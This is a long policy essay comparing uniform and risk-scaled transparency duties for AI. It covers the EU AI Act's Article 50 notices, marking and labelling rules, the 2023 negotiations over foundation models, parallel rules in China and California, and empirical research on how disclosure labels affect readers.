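# Uniform versus risk-scaled transparency obligations for AI systems

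## Who must disclose what, and the two ways to assign the duty

Transparency obligations for AI systems legally require companies and public bodies to give out information about the AI they build or use. The company behind a chatbot may have to tell customers that they are writing to a machine. The maker of software that ranks job applicants may have to keep a technical file ready for inspectors. Disclosure is only one way laws pursue transparency. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) cites an audit of 129 AI regulations in which Sloane and Wüllhorst found disclosure requirements in 27% of the transparency mandates.

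A legislature can impose the same disclosure duty on every AI system, or it can sort systems by risk and require more of the riskier ones. Risk-based regulation is now the dominant approach to AI worldwide, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). Its best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI, or the Omnibus), which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The Act also contains disclosure duties that apply regardless of risk tier, which popular descriptions of it tend to miss.

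### The five parts of a disclosure duty

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give specified information about an AI system to users, business customers, a regulator or the public. It has five parts: who discloses, to whom, what, when, and who checks.

EU law divides disclosure duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) classify a media outlet whose editors write news with an AI tool as a deployer, but not a business that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether to use AI. Under the guidelines, a company that builds an image generator in-house and makes deepfakes with it is both a provider and a deployer,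 so it must make both sets of disclosures.

What is worth disclosing depends largely on the recipient. A bank's customer needs a notice by the first exchange that they are talking to a chatbot, so they can decide how far to trust its answers. The technical file on a high-risk system (one in the AI Act's heavily regulated tier) is meant for regulators. The training chapter *Transparency towards Stakeholders* explains that market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product rules, can obtain documentation, data sets and in certain cases source code, none of which would help the bank's customer. A published safety report is for outsiders who want to compare companies or hold them to their commitments. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre for research on foundation models, proposed such a report for the most influential models. The developer would post on its website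 which behaviours it permits and prohibits, how the model performed on a set of risk categories, and how the company manages risk.

Disclosure also serves firms that build products on someone else's model. A hospital that builds a chatbot on a ready-made language model remains responsible for its patients' data but cannot see inside the model. The AI Act therefore requires the model's provider to give such firms a description of the intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the input and output formats, and the type and origin of the training data.

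One very full document probably could not serve everybody, because detail that helps an inspector can also help an attacker. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* gives the example of a university's cheating detector, which a student who knows how it works may be able to get round. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. US cybersecurity rules already split information this way. All public companies must describe publicly how they manage cybersecurity risk, while operators of critical infrastructure report incidents and vulnerabilities to regulators in confidence. *Unmitigated?* (2026) draws on that precedent for AI, but holds that confidential reports should supplement public ones, not replace them.

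The timing of disclosure also varies. A provider prepares a technical file before the system reaches the market, while an incident report follows a failure. The workshop participants raised a case in between, where a developer knows of a hazard but has no remedy yet. Without some legal protection, that developer has good reason to keep quiet.

Market surveillance authorities enforce the chatbot notice, and the EU's AI Office oversees general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms can build into many systems. Checks on high-risk systems are often weaker than the word "regulated" suggests. The legal scholar Martin Ebers, cited in *Bounding the Black Box*, objects that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. Even good enforcement doesn't guarantee that disclosure is useful. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026)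 warns that disclosure rules may be feasible and cheap to adopt yet give consumers nothing they can act on.

### Uniform, function-triggered and risk-scaled duties

Under a uniform duty, the law requires the same disclosures for every system in scope, whatever its risk. Under a risk-scaled duty, someone must first place each system in a tier, a legal class of systems or companies that carry the same duties. Each higher tier requires everything the lower tier does, plus further items, more detail or a stricter check. The threshold is the number or test that separates one tier from the next, such as the provider's intended use for the system or the amount of computation used to train a model.

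A function-triggered duty falls between uniform and risk-scaled duties. It applies to every system that performs a given function, such as chatting with users or generating deepfakes, and it is uniform within that category. A chatbot that sells shoes must give the same notice as one that counsels distressed teenagers, and nobody has to estimate how much harm either could do.

Legislators have harm in mind when they choose which functions trigger a duty. The European Commission, for example, justifies the EU's notices by the risks of impersonation, deception, manipulation and fraud. But legislators judge the risk once for a whole class of systems, without examining any individual system. The legal scholar Gustavo Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), calls this an abstract risk assessment. In a concrete assessment, a company judges the risk of its own product in its own setting.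 A function-triggered duty needs only an abstract assessment, while a risk-scaled law can use either kind. The AI Act uses both, so companies help decide how heavy their own duties are.

### Why the four-level pyramid misleads

The usual picture of the AI Act is a pyramid. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page shows four levels, with unacceptable risk (banned) at the top, then high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk at the base. Most accounts put the notices required by Article 50, which covers chatbots, synthetic content and deepfakes, at the "limited" level. The page accompanying the July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), likewise presents systems with "transparency risks" as one of four categories. So does the diagram in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing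 its research service updated in October 2026.

Gasiola checked the picture against the legal text. For a set of tiers to work, every system has to belong to exactly one of them, and each tier needs its own package of rules. Article 50 meets neither condition. Its notices bind high-risk systems as well as harmless ones. And there is no package, since each notice has its own trigger and a company owes only those that its system sets off. He concludes that Article 50 runs in parallel to the risk classification and forms no level within it. (He also found a level that the pyramid leaves out, for systems in a listed high-risk area that pose no significant risk. Their providers escape most of the high-risk duties but must document why.)

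Suppose an employer uses a chatbot to interview job applicants and score them. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, so the pyramid puts this system on the second level, but the "limited risk" notice one level down still applies. The provider must ensure that applicants know they are talking to a machine. Once the high-risk rules apply, the employer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in a decision about them. The Commission's guidelines treat these two notices as complementary and allow a company to combine them in one message, which seems inconsistent with the four categories in the guidelines' opening paragraphs. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states more plainly in *Transparency obligations* that the high-risk duties apply "in addition to" the Article 50 notices.

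The two kinds of duty take effect at different times. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. For sixteen months, the interviewing chatbot is therefore subject to the function-triggered notice but not yet to the risk-scaled duties.

### Proportionality and the case for scaling

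EU legislators had a legal reason to sort AI systems by risk. Proportionality is a binding principle of EU law. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) sets out its three requirements: a measure must be suitable (capable of achieving its aim), necessary (no more burdensome than the aim requires) and balanced (its burden reasonable in relation to the gain). The Act's definition of an AI system covers a great deal of harmless software. Gasiola points to the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which found that mandatory requirements for every system within the definition, regardless of risk, would be disproportionate.

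The legal principle rests on three premises. Information is worth more where the possible harm is greater. Producing it costs money. The people who receive it have limited attention, so putting warnings on everything weakens the important ones. Roughly, a disclosure is worth requiring when p × h > c, where p is the chance that the disclosure leads someone to prevent the harm, h is the size of that harm, and c is the burden of the disclosure, including the reader's time. If h differs enormously between a spam filter and a system that screens welfare claims, and c is substantial, then a law that requires the same disclosure for both will require too much for the spam filter or too little for the welfare system.

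The evidence for the premise about attention is mixed. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* examined how much detail about AI use readers want in news articles, and participants reported different needs in different domains, which fits the idea of scaling. But some also complained that short labels left out information they wanted, such as the outlet's AI policy or a contact for reporting errors, so a label can be easy to read but too short to be useful.

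Proportionality does not rule out uniform duties either. When c is close to zero, as with a one-line notice, the inequality holds even for fairly harmless systems. The principle also does not specify how much evaluation effort EU law can justify demanding of a company, which the proportionality paper describes as an open question.

### The case for a uniform duty

The weak point of the inequality is h, which nobody observes in advance. Regulators conventionally treat risk as probability times impact, and *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that this approach fails for the most advanced models, whose dangers include "unknown unknowns". The paper criticises risk tiers without calling for uniform duties, but its criticism supplies the first premise of the argument for uniform duties. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) adds that the Commission,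 from the impact assessment of 2021 to its guidelines of 2025, never presented a specific method for calculating risk. The EU's tiers rest on legislative judgement, which may be good but which no one can check against a measurement.

If a company's duties increase sharply at a threshold, the company also has an incentive to avoid them by staying just below it, either by changing the product or by describing it differently. A uniform duty does not create this incentive, although a company can still try to avoid a duty triggered by a product's function, for example by arguing that its product is not really a chatbot.

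The remaining premise is that a uniform rule is simpler, because a company can read its duty directly from the statute without first having to work out which tier it belongs to. According to Gasiola, a firm that cannot tell which tier applies either follows the stricter rules to be safe or follows the looser ones and risks a penalty.

Sorting models into tiers well requires some disclosure first. This seems to me the strongest argument, because it does not depend on risk being unknowable. Stanford CRFM, for example, declined to say how much influence on society should put a model in a heavier tier, partly because companies disclosed so little that their models' existing influence was hard to judge.

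AI systems can differ in risk even when we are uncertain how risky each one is, but a uniform rule imposes the same duty on all their developers. If that duty is light enough for the makers of spam filters, it will reveal little about a model that might help someone attack a power grid. The premises give good reason for a light duty on everyone, but much weaker reason to think that nobody should owe more.

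### The European dispute of 2023

That last question nearly kept the AI Act from passing. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for foundation models (called general-purpose AI models in the final Act), the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position with obligations for all foundation models, regardless of risk category. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, recount what followed.

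By 24 October 2023 the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiered rules for foundation models. Spain, which then chaired the Council of member states, had proposed the plan. According to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the first tier set transparency requirements for all foundation models, with additional requirements for "very capable" ones. A stricter regime would have involved adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards, according to Verfassungsblog (2023).

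One AI provider responded with its own paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It opposed thresholds based on training computation or number of users because neither measures danger. A model with few users can have large effects if those users make decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people may use another for trivia. If legislators insisted on a tier, the paper recommended basing it on tests of what models can do, much as crash tests judge a car by its performance rather than how it was made, and leaving the specifics to voluntary codes. It also recommended that companies disclose how they test for weaknesses, but not the results. The objection to crude proxies is strong, but the alternative was hardly ready. The paper itself described such tests as very nascent and acknowledged that capability is different from risk.

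On 9 November, three Council members, France, Germany and Italy, turned against binding rules for foundation models under pressure from national AI companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany feared that regulation would hold them back against American and Chinese competitors. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early.

Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in a short joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that risk lies in the application of AI and not in the technology, so they opposed two tiers for models. Instead, every developer of a foundation model would publish a model card, a short standard document covering details such as the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations and the results of bias studies. They called this "mandatory self-regulation".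 A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first, and they could be introduced later only if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches. The duty was uniform, with almost no provision for the fifth part, who checks.

On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise, with model cards for all general-purpose models and extra monitoring for those with systemic risk. Spain's next draft, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) of 28 November, would require every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate and document it and to publish a summary of its training content. Providers of systemic-risk models would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against intrusion. The draft presumed that a model posed systemic risk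 if its training took more than 10^26 operations or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Three days later Stanford CRFM published its own two-tier compromise, which would require any commercial or well-resourced provider to publish a transparency report for each of its foundation models.

Not all of industry wanted lighter rules. DigitalEurope, a trade association, opposed the two tiers, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. Stanford CRFM noted that Parliament, Spain and the three dissenting governments all accepted some mandatory transparency for every foundation model. They disagreed about whether the most capable models should have additional obligations, and whether anyone would enforce them. The final Act kept both tiers, with documentation duties for general-purpose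 models and additional duties for those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the November draft.

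## Duties that apply to every system of a kind

Article 50 of the EU AI Act contains four duties that depend on what a system does. Providers must tell people when they are talking to a machine, and must mark generated content so that software can recognise it as generated. Deployers must tell people when using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must label deepfakes and some published text.

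All four duties have applied since 2 August 2026, even to systems released earlier. The only grace period was for marking. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that providers of generative systems released before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. By contrast, the high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes substantially after the rules take effect, according to the law firm COBALT.

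The four duties are uniform, but the maximum fine for breaching any of them depends on the company's size. The maximum is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower, and the Omnibus extended that relief to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the small-business category.

### Telling people they are talking to a machine

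A provider must give this notice when its AI system holds a direct, two-way exchange with a person. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission includes voice assistants, customer-service bots, AI companions and robotic pets among these systems. The duty does not cover spam filters, recommender systems or translation tools. It also does not cover software that helps a human customer-service agent write replies, because the customer is still dealing with the agent.

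The duty is harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, because the provider often cannot know whom the agent will deal with. Under the Commission's guidelines, an agent must identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. It must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. Article 50 mentions only disclosing that a person is interacting with an AI system, so this second requirement looks more like a new duty than an interpretation, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

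The Act does not prescribe any wording, so a plain sentence at the start of the chat will do. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is the word "assistant" or a general statement that services on the website use AI.

One notice is usually enough, but the Commission's guidelines reintroduce risk as a factor. The Commission expects periodic reminders where users are children or may be in distress, where they may become attached to an AI companion, and where a bot gives financial, legal or health advice. A chatbot that counsels distressed teenagers therefore probably needs reminders that one selling shoes does not.

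The duty has two exceptions. Providers need not disclose what is already obvious, or systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. The second exception covers an AI agent working undercover for the police, but not a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public, which must identify itself.

### Marking generated content

Providers of systems that generate or manipulate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form, which can be invisible to people. They must also give anyone who might see the content a way to detect the mark. The Commission treats a mark that nobody can check as a breach.

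The duty does not cover standard editing, changes that leave the meaning of the input substantially intact, or authorised crime-fighting. The same program may therefore have to mark some of its outputs but not others. Under the guidelines, a translation needs no mark but a summary does. A photo editor can remove red-eye or colour a black-and-white picture without marking the result, but must mark it after replacing a face. Source code and very short outputs are out of scope. The Commission also exempts technical material that stays inside a company, on grounds of proportionality, although Article 50 lists no such exception.

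The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible, so a provider that does what is feasible today complies even if a determined person can still strip the mark. The Commission admitted in its May draft that no single technique works reliably across all kinds of content, but providers can combine techniques. Alexander Bibi, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act transparency guidelines issued*, therefore went too far when he called the duty "inherently theoretical for now" because of that admission.

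### Emotion recognition, deepfakes and public-interest text

A deployer that uses AI to infer people's emotions or sort them into categories, such as age groups, from their biometric data must tell those people. The notice only has to state that the system is running, though data protection law may separately require the deployer to explain why. The Commission's examples are a pop-up before a computer game that reads the player's face, and a sign at each entrance to an exhibition room where cameras estimate visitors' ages. Deployers need not give notice of systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

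EU law bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and classes its other uses as high-risk. Those uses will carry much heavier duties in addition to this notice, but only from December 2027, so people must rely more on the notice until then. Some biometric categorisation will never be high-risk, and for those systems the notice is most of what the Act provides.

Deployers must also label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented person can be a deepfake, but a picture of a dragon cannot. The deployer's intentions do not matter. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, deployers need only disclose the deepfake in a way that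 does not spoil the work. Authorised crime-fighting is again exempt.

The largest gap concerns private individuals. Someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and spreads it on social media does not have to label it, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The tool's provider must still put a machine-readable mark in the file, but viewers will learn of it only if they or the platform check for it.

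The text duty is narrower, covering only AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. It does not apply if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for the text and either a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The crime-fighting exception also applies.

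### The guidelines and the voluntary code

The European Commission approved the text of its guidelines on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties began, so companies had little time with the official interpretation. Under the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. The Commission's page for the guidelines, which now offers the translations, was last updated on 5 November.

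A code of practice published on 10 June 2026 covers how to mark and label content. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate. It does not cover chatbot or emotion recognition notices.

Jones Day (2026) reports that the code requires at least two layers of machine-readable marking where necessary, because no single technique meets all four legal requirements. The layers are metadata that the provider signs digitally and a watermark that people cannot perceive. Providers may add fingerprinting or logging, which need a registry of past outputs. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, observes that only C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin, meets the code's description of signed metadata. The code may therefore favor C2PA in practice, although it is formally neutral.

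Deployers who sign the European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content commit to using a visible icon or label that people will notice under normal conditions, and to having internal review procedures in proportion to their size (Munch, 2026).

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, roughly half of them small and recent companies. The European Commission's list of providers includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI or the image generator Midjourney. Google already had a watermark, SynthID, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names OpenAI, NVIDIA and Apple among Google's partners on transparency tools.

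Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission expects a company that doesn't sign to compare its own measures with the code's and explain how they satisfy the law. It also warns of more requests for information and says that different national authorities will assess such companies individually. Signatories can point to the code instead, and authorities may take their compliance into account when setting a fine.

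### China and California

China's labelling measures, which the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued in March 2025, have applied since 1 September 2025. Providers must put a hidden label in the metadata of generated files, and a visible or audible one on content that could confuse the public, such as synthetic voices and swapped faces. The measures go further than the EU's rules in two ways. Users who post generated content must declare it, with no general exemption for personal use, and platforms must check files for hidden labels and warn viewers when they find one. Under the AI Act, a platform that only transmits other people's content does not have to label it, and the Commission only encourages it to preserve existing marks. The Chinese rules also have a gap, because a provider may supply content without a visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility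 for labelling, and the provider keeps a record for at least six months.

California's Assembly Bill 2013 concerns what goes into a system. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI available to Californians have had to publish a high-level summary of their training data, whether the system writes poems or medical advice. The law firm MS Law Group lists the contents: where the data came from, how and when the developer collected and used it, how it serves the system's purpose, and whether it includes personal information, protected intellectual property or synthetic material. The developer does not have to release the data sets. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets and compel speech, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. (The EU requires a similar summary for general-purpose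 models, as one of its model-level duties.)

### Where uniform duties still draw lines

Even under a uniform duty, a company must work out whether the duty applies to it, which is sometimes no easier than judging how dangerous its product is.

The Act's notice requirement depends on the technology a system uses, although the harm that justifies the notice is deception. The Act's definition of AI excludes automated out-of-office emails and rule-based quick replies. A bank could therefore run a scripted chat window without a notice, even if some customers took it for a person, but would need one for a stilted chatbot built on a language model.

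The exception for obvious AI is harder to apply. A provider must show that an average member of its reasonably foreseeable audience, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. A code assistant available only to professional developers qualifies. The Commission rules the exception out where children, elderly people or people with little knowledge of AI may use the system and find its nature less obvious, so most consumer chatbots do not qualify. Nils Rauer of Pinsent Masons doubts that small companies without lawyers can turn this standard into design decisions. It is sensible for them to show the notice anyway, since doing so costs almost nothing.

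Some American states require AI disclosure only in certain circumstances. MS Law Group reports that Maine requires a notice only where a reasonable consumer would otherwise believe they were dealing with a human. In Utah, most businesses must disclose AI use only if the consumer asks, but people in regulated occupations must disclose it unprompted in high-risk interactions.

Editorial review is the most flexible of the three boundaries. Under the Commission's minimum standard, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and check the facts. A spelling check doesn't count, and a substantive AI edit after sign-off cancels the exception. So a weather service must label an AI-written storm warning that it posts automatically, but not one that an official has properly approved. That seems reasonable, because the official is then responsible for the content. But outsiders can't tell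 whether the official read the warning or just clicked "approve". Readers of an unlabelled article also can't tell whether a person wrote it, a person reviewed an AI draft, or the publisher broke the law.

### Would companies disclose without a law?

Some economic research casts doubt on the need for any mandate. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that buyers can force sellers to disclose by treating silence as bad news.

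Suppose that products have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, that each seller can prove its own quality for free, and that buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If no seller discloses, every product sells for 0.5, so sellers above 0.5 do better by disclosing. Once they do, buyers know that the remaining products lie between 0 and 0.5 and will pay only 0.25 for one, so sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 disclose as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing.

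It needs strong conditions: disclosure must be cheap and truthful, and buyers must know that the seller has the information, agree on what counts as good, and draw the right conclusion from the seller's silence.

Small departures leave much undisclosed. If disclosure costs c and sellers below some quality t stay silent, buyers pay t/2 for a silent product. A seller at t is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, the bottom fifth of the market discloses nothing. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) analysed what happens when some sellers have no information to disclose. If a quarter of the sellers in this example have never tested their products, those who tested and landed in the bottom third can stay silent and pass as untested. This fits AI fairly well, because outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that never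 tested a model for some hazard from one that tested it and disliked the result.

Buyers also fail to infer bad news from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player saw a number and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent, and the other had to guess it. The first player earned more from higher guesses. Players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and without repeated feedback the guessers were not suspicious enough of silence.

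In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) found a similar pattern in American supermarkets. Before nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s, low-fat salad dressings carried them voluntarily and most of the fattiest ones did not. Once all dressings had labels, the fattiest lost market share, so shoppers had evidently not inferred that a dressing without a label was probably high in fat.

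People who use AI to make content have an incentive to hide it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, report thirteen experiments in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Users who stay silent avoid this loss of trust unless readers assume that silence means AI. Human writers could in theory create that assumption by proving that they wrote their own work, but such proof is hard to give. Market pressure alone probably won't lead people to label AI-made content, which is a fair argument for a mandate if the labels do some good.

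### What labels do to readers

Labelling only some content can mislead people about the rest. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 online participants a mix of true and false news headlines. In one condition, some false headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that had them, but participants rated the unlabelled headlines as more accurate than a control group did.

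A further experiment with 1,568 participants measured willingness to share. Without any labels, people considered sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. With labels on some of them, the figure fell to 16.1% for the labelled ones and rose to 36.2% for the rest. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the rise for unlabelled false headlines disappeared and slightly reversed, presumably because a missing label no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check.

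These were warnings about falsehood, so applying this to AI labels is an inference, but the same arithmetic holds. If a is the share of images that are AI-made and m is the share of those that carry a label, then the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made is a(1 − m)/(1 − am). Suppose half of all images are AI-made. If 40% of the AI-made images carry labels, 37.5% of unlabelled images are AI-made, and a viewer who takes a missing label as a sign of authenticity will often be wrong. If 95% carry labels, the figure drops below 5%, and the viewer will rarely be wrong. A uniform duty therefore depends on near-complete compliance, unlike a warning on a single dangerous product.

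Before the duty took effect, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators in *Missing the Mark* and found that only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% had visible deepfake labels. Viewers may also not be told that content is AI-made once it is shared. The publication Indicator (2025) made 516 posts of AI-made images and videos on large social platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Both tests measured voluntary practice, so the numbers should have improved since August 2026, at least among providers, though the platforms' own obligations under the AI Act have hardly changed.

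Labels have mixed effects even when readers see them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message arguing for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were, how accurate participants judged them to be or how willing participants were to share them.

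This weakens the case for using labels to blunt AI propaganda. But readers who ignored the label were not necessarily making a mistake, because a good argument is just as good when a machine writes it. The phrase "expert AI model" may also have reassured some of them.

AI labels make people believe news headlines less. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant no human had been involved, which suggests that a label describing what the AI did would mislead them less.

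More detailed disclosure can also reduce trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* compared no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one in an experiment with 40 news readers. Only the detailed disclosure reduced trust, while both disclosures led readers to check sources more often. The small sample makes this weak evidence, but more checking with no loss of trust is about what a legislator would want from a short notice.

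The most discouraging results concern deepfakes, which may keep influencing viewers even after a label correctly identifies them as fake. In three experiments reported in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed 175, 275 and 223 participants a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging guilt after a specific warning that the video was fake, including people who believed the warning.

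Repetition makes these problems worse. The Commission warns providers about "banner blindness", where people stop seeing a notice that appears everywhere. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply on the second exposure. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention longer. This is in tension with the Commission's advice to use standard icons, which people recognise more easily but may also stop noticing sooner. The studies of AI labels measured reactions to a handful of labels in one sitting, so they probably overstate the effect labels will have once people have seen thousands.

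### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider, two American law professors, conclude that mandated disclosure rarely helps the people it is meant for. Their paper *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) examine disclosure in loans, medical consent, online contracts and many other fields.

For a disclosure to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it properly, and ordinary people must notice it, read it, understand it and use it to decide better. If any step fails, the disclosure fails. Long documents overwhelm readers, and even short ones compete for attention with every other disclosure people see in a day. Simplifying a form doesn't help much if the decision is complicated, and most people would rather have advice than data.

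Ben-Shahar and Schneider also explain that legislators keep passing such laws because disclosure looks cheap, offends few people and lets a government show that it has acted. They consider this harmful because a useless disclosure can take the place of a rule that would have protected someone.

Evidence from software licences supports the objection that people rarely read disclosures. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 households' visits to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too quickly to have read much of it.

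The usual reply is that disclosure does not need many readers. Journalists, researchers, competitors, lawyers and regulators read documents that consumers ignore, and a company may improve its product because it expects them to. The salad dressings are a good example of disclosure that works, because the compulsory label changed what people bought. They are a better example than restaurant hygiene grades, which were a standard one for years. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) studied Los Angeles County's rule that restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and found better inspection scores and about 20% fewer hospital admissions for food-borne illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reanalysed the health data and found no effect on health. It traced the apparent benefit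 to a salmonella outbreak that had raised illness in Southern California before the grades were introduced.

The reply also fits some AI disclosures much better than others. Hardly any chatbot users will read California's training-data summaries, but a publisher's lawyer looking for copied books may read them closely if they are specific enough to be useful. Machine-readable marks do not depend on lay readers, because a platform or newsroom can scan for them automatically. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections to disclosure for lay decision-makers have much less force in such cases.

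The chatbot notice and the deepfake label have no such second audience. They are short and appear at the moment of decision, so they avoid the worst problem of the licence agreement, but they work only if the person they are shown to notices and cares. The notice about emotion recognition is weaker still because, although a museum visitor who reads it can leave, a passenger who needs the train still has to walk past the camera.

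## Sorting AI systems by intended use

A job applicant who is told that an AI system is assessing her still does not know which criteria it applies to her CV or how often it misjudges people like her. The AI Act's duties to record and explain such information apply to high-risk systems, which the Act identifies mainly by the use their providers intend for them.

Suppose a firm of 40 people sells employers a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Article 6 of the Act sets out how the firm must determine whether its tool is high-risk.

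### The Article 6 test

The tool must first be an AI system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the Act's definition, which mainly requires a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The ranking tool qualifies because it learned from past hiring decisions what a promising CV looks like. A program that follows a human-written rule to discard every application without a driving licence probably does not qualify.

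The firm then checks the product route in Article 6(1). This covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on machinery, lifts and toys. It applies only if the product also needs an assessment by an outside body before it can go on sale. A lift controller may meet both conditions. Recruitment software isn't covered by the listed laws, so the firm moves on to the next check.

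Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It lists particular uses within each area, and a system qualifies only if it is intended for one of those uses. For recruitment, the listed uses are placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The ranking tool does the last two, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as a standard example of high-risk AI.

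The provider largely controls its product's intended purpose. As the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines it, this is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The firm must classify the tool before selling it, whether or not any employer ever uses it. (A sentence in the terms of service that rules out recruitment would not help if the brochure showed recruiters at work.)

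According to the European Commission, the firm's use of the tool can be on the list even if a human recruiter always makes the final choice, because human involvement does not change what the tool is for. The tool only has to influence the decision appreciably, for instance by drawing up the shortlist.

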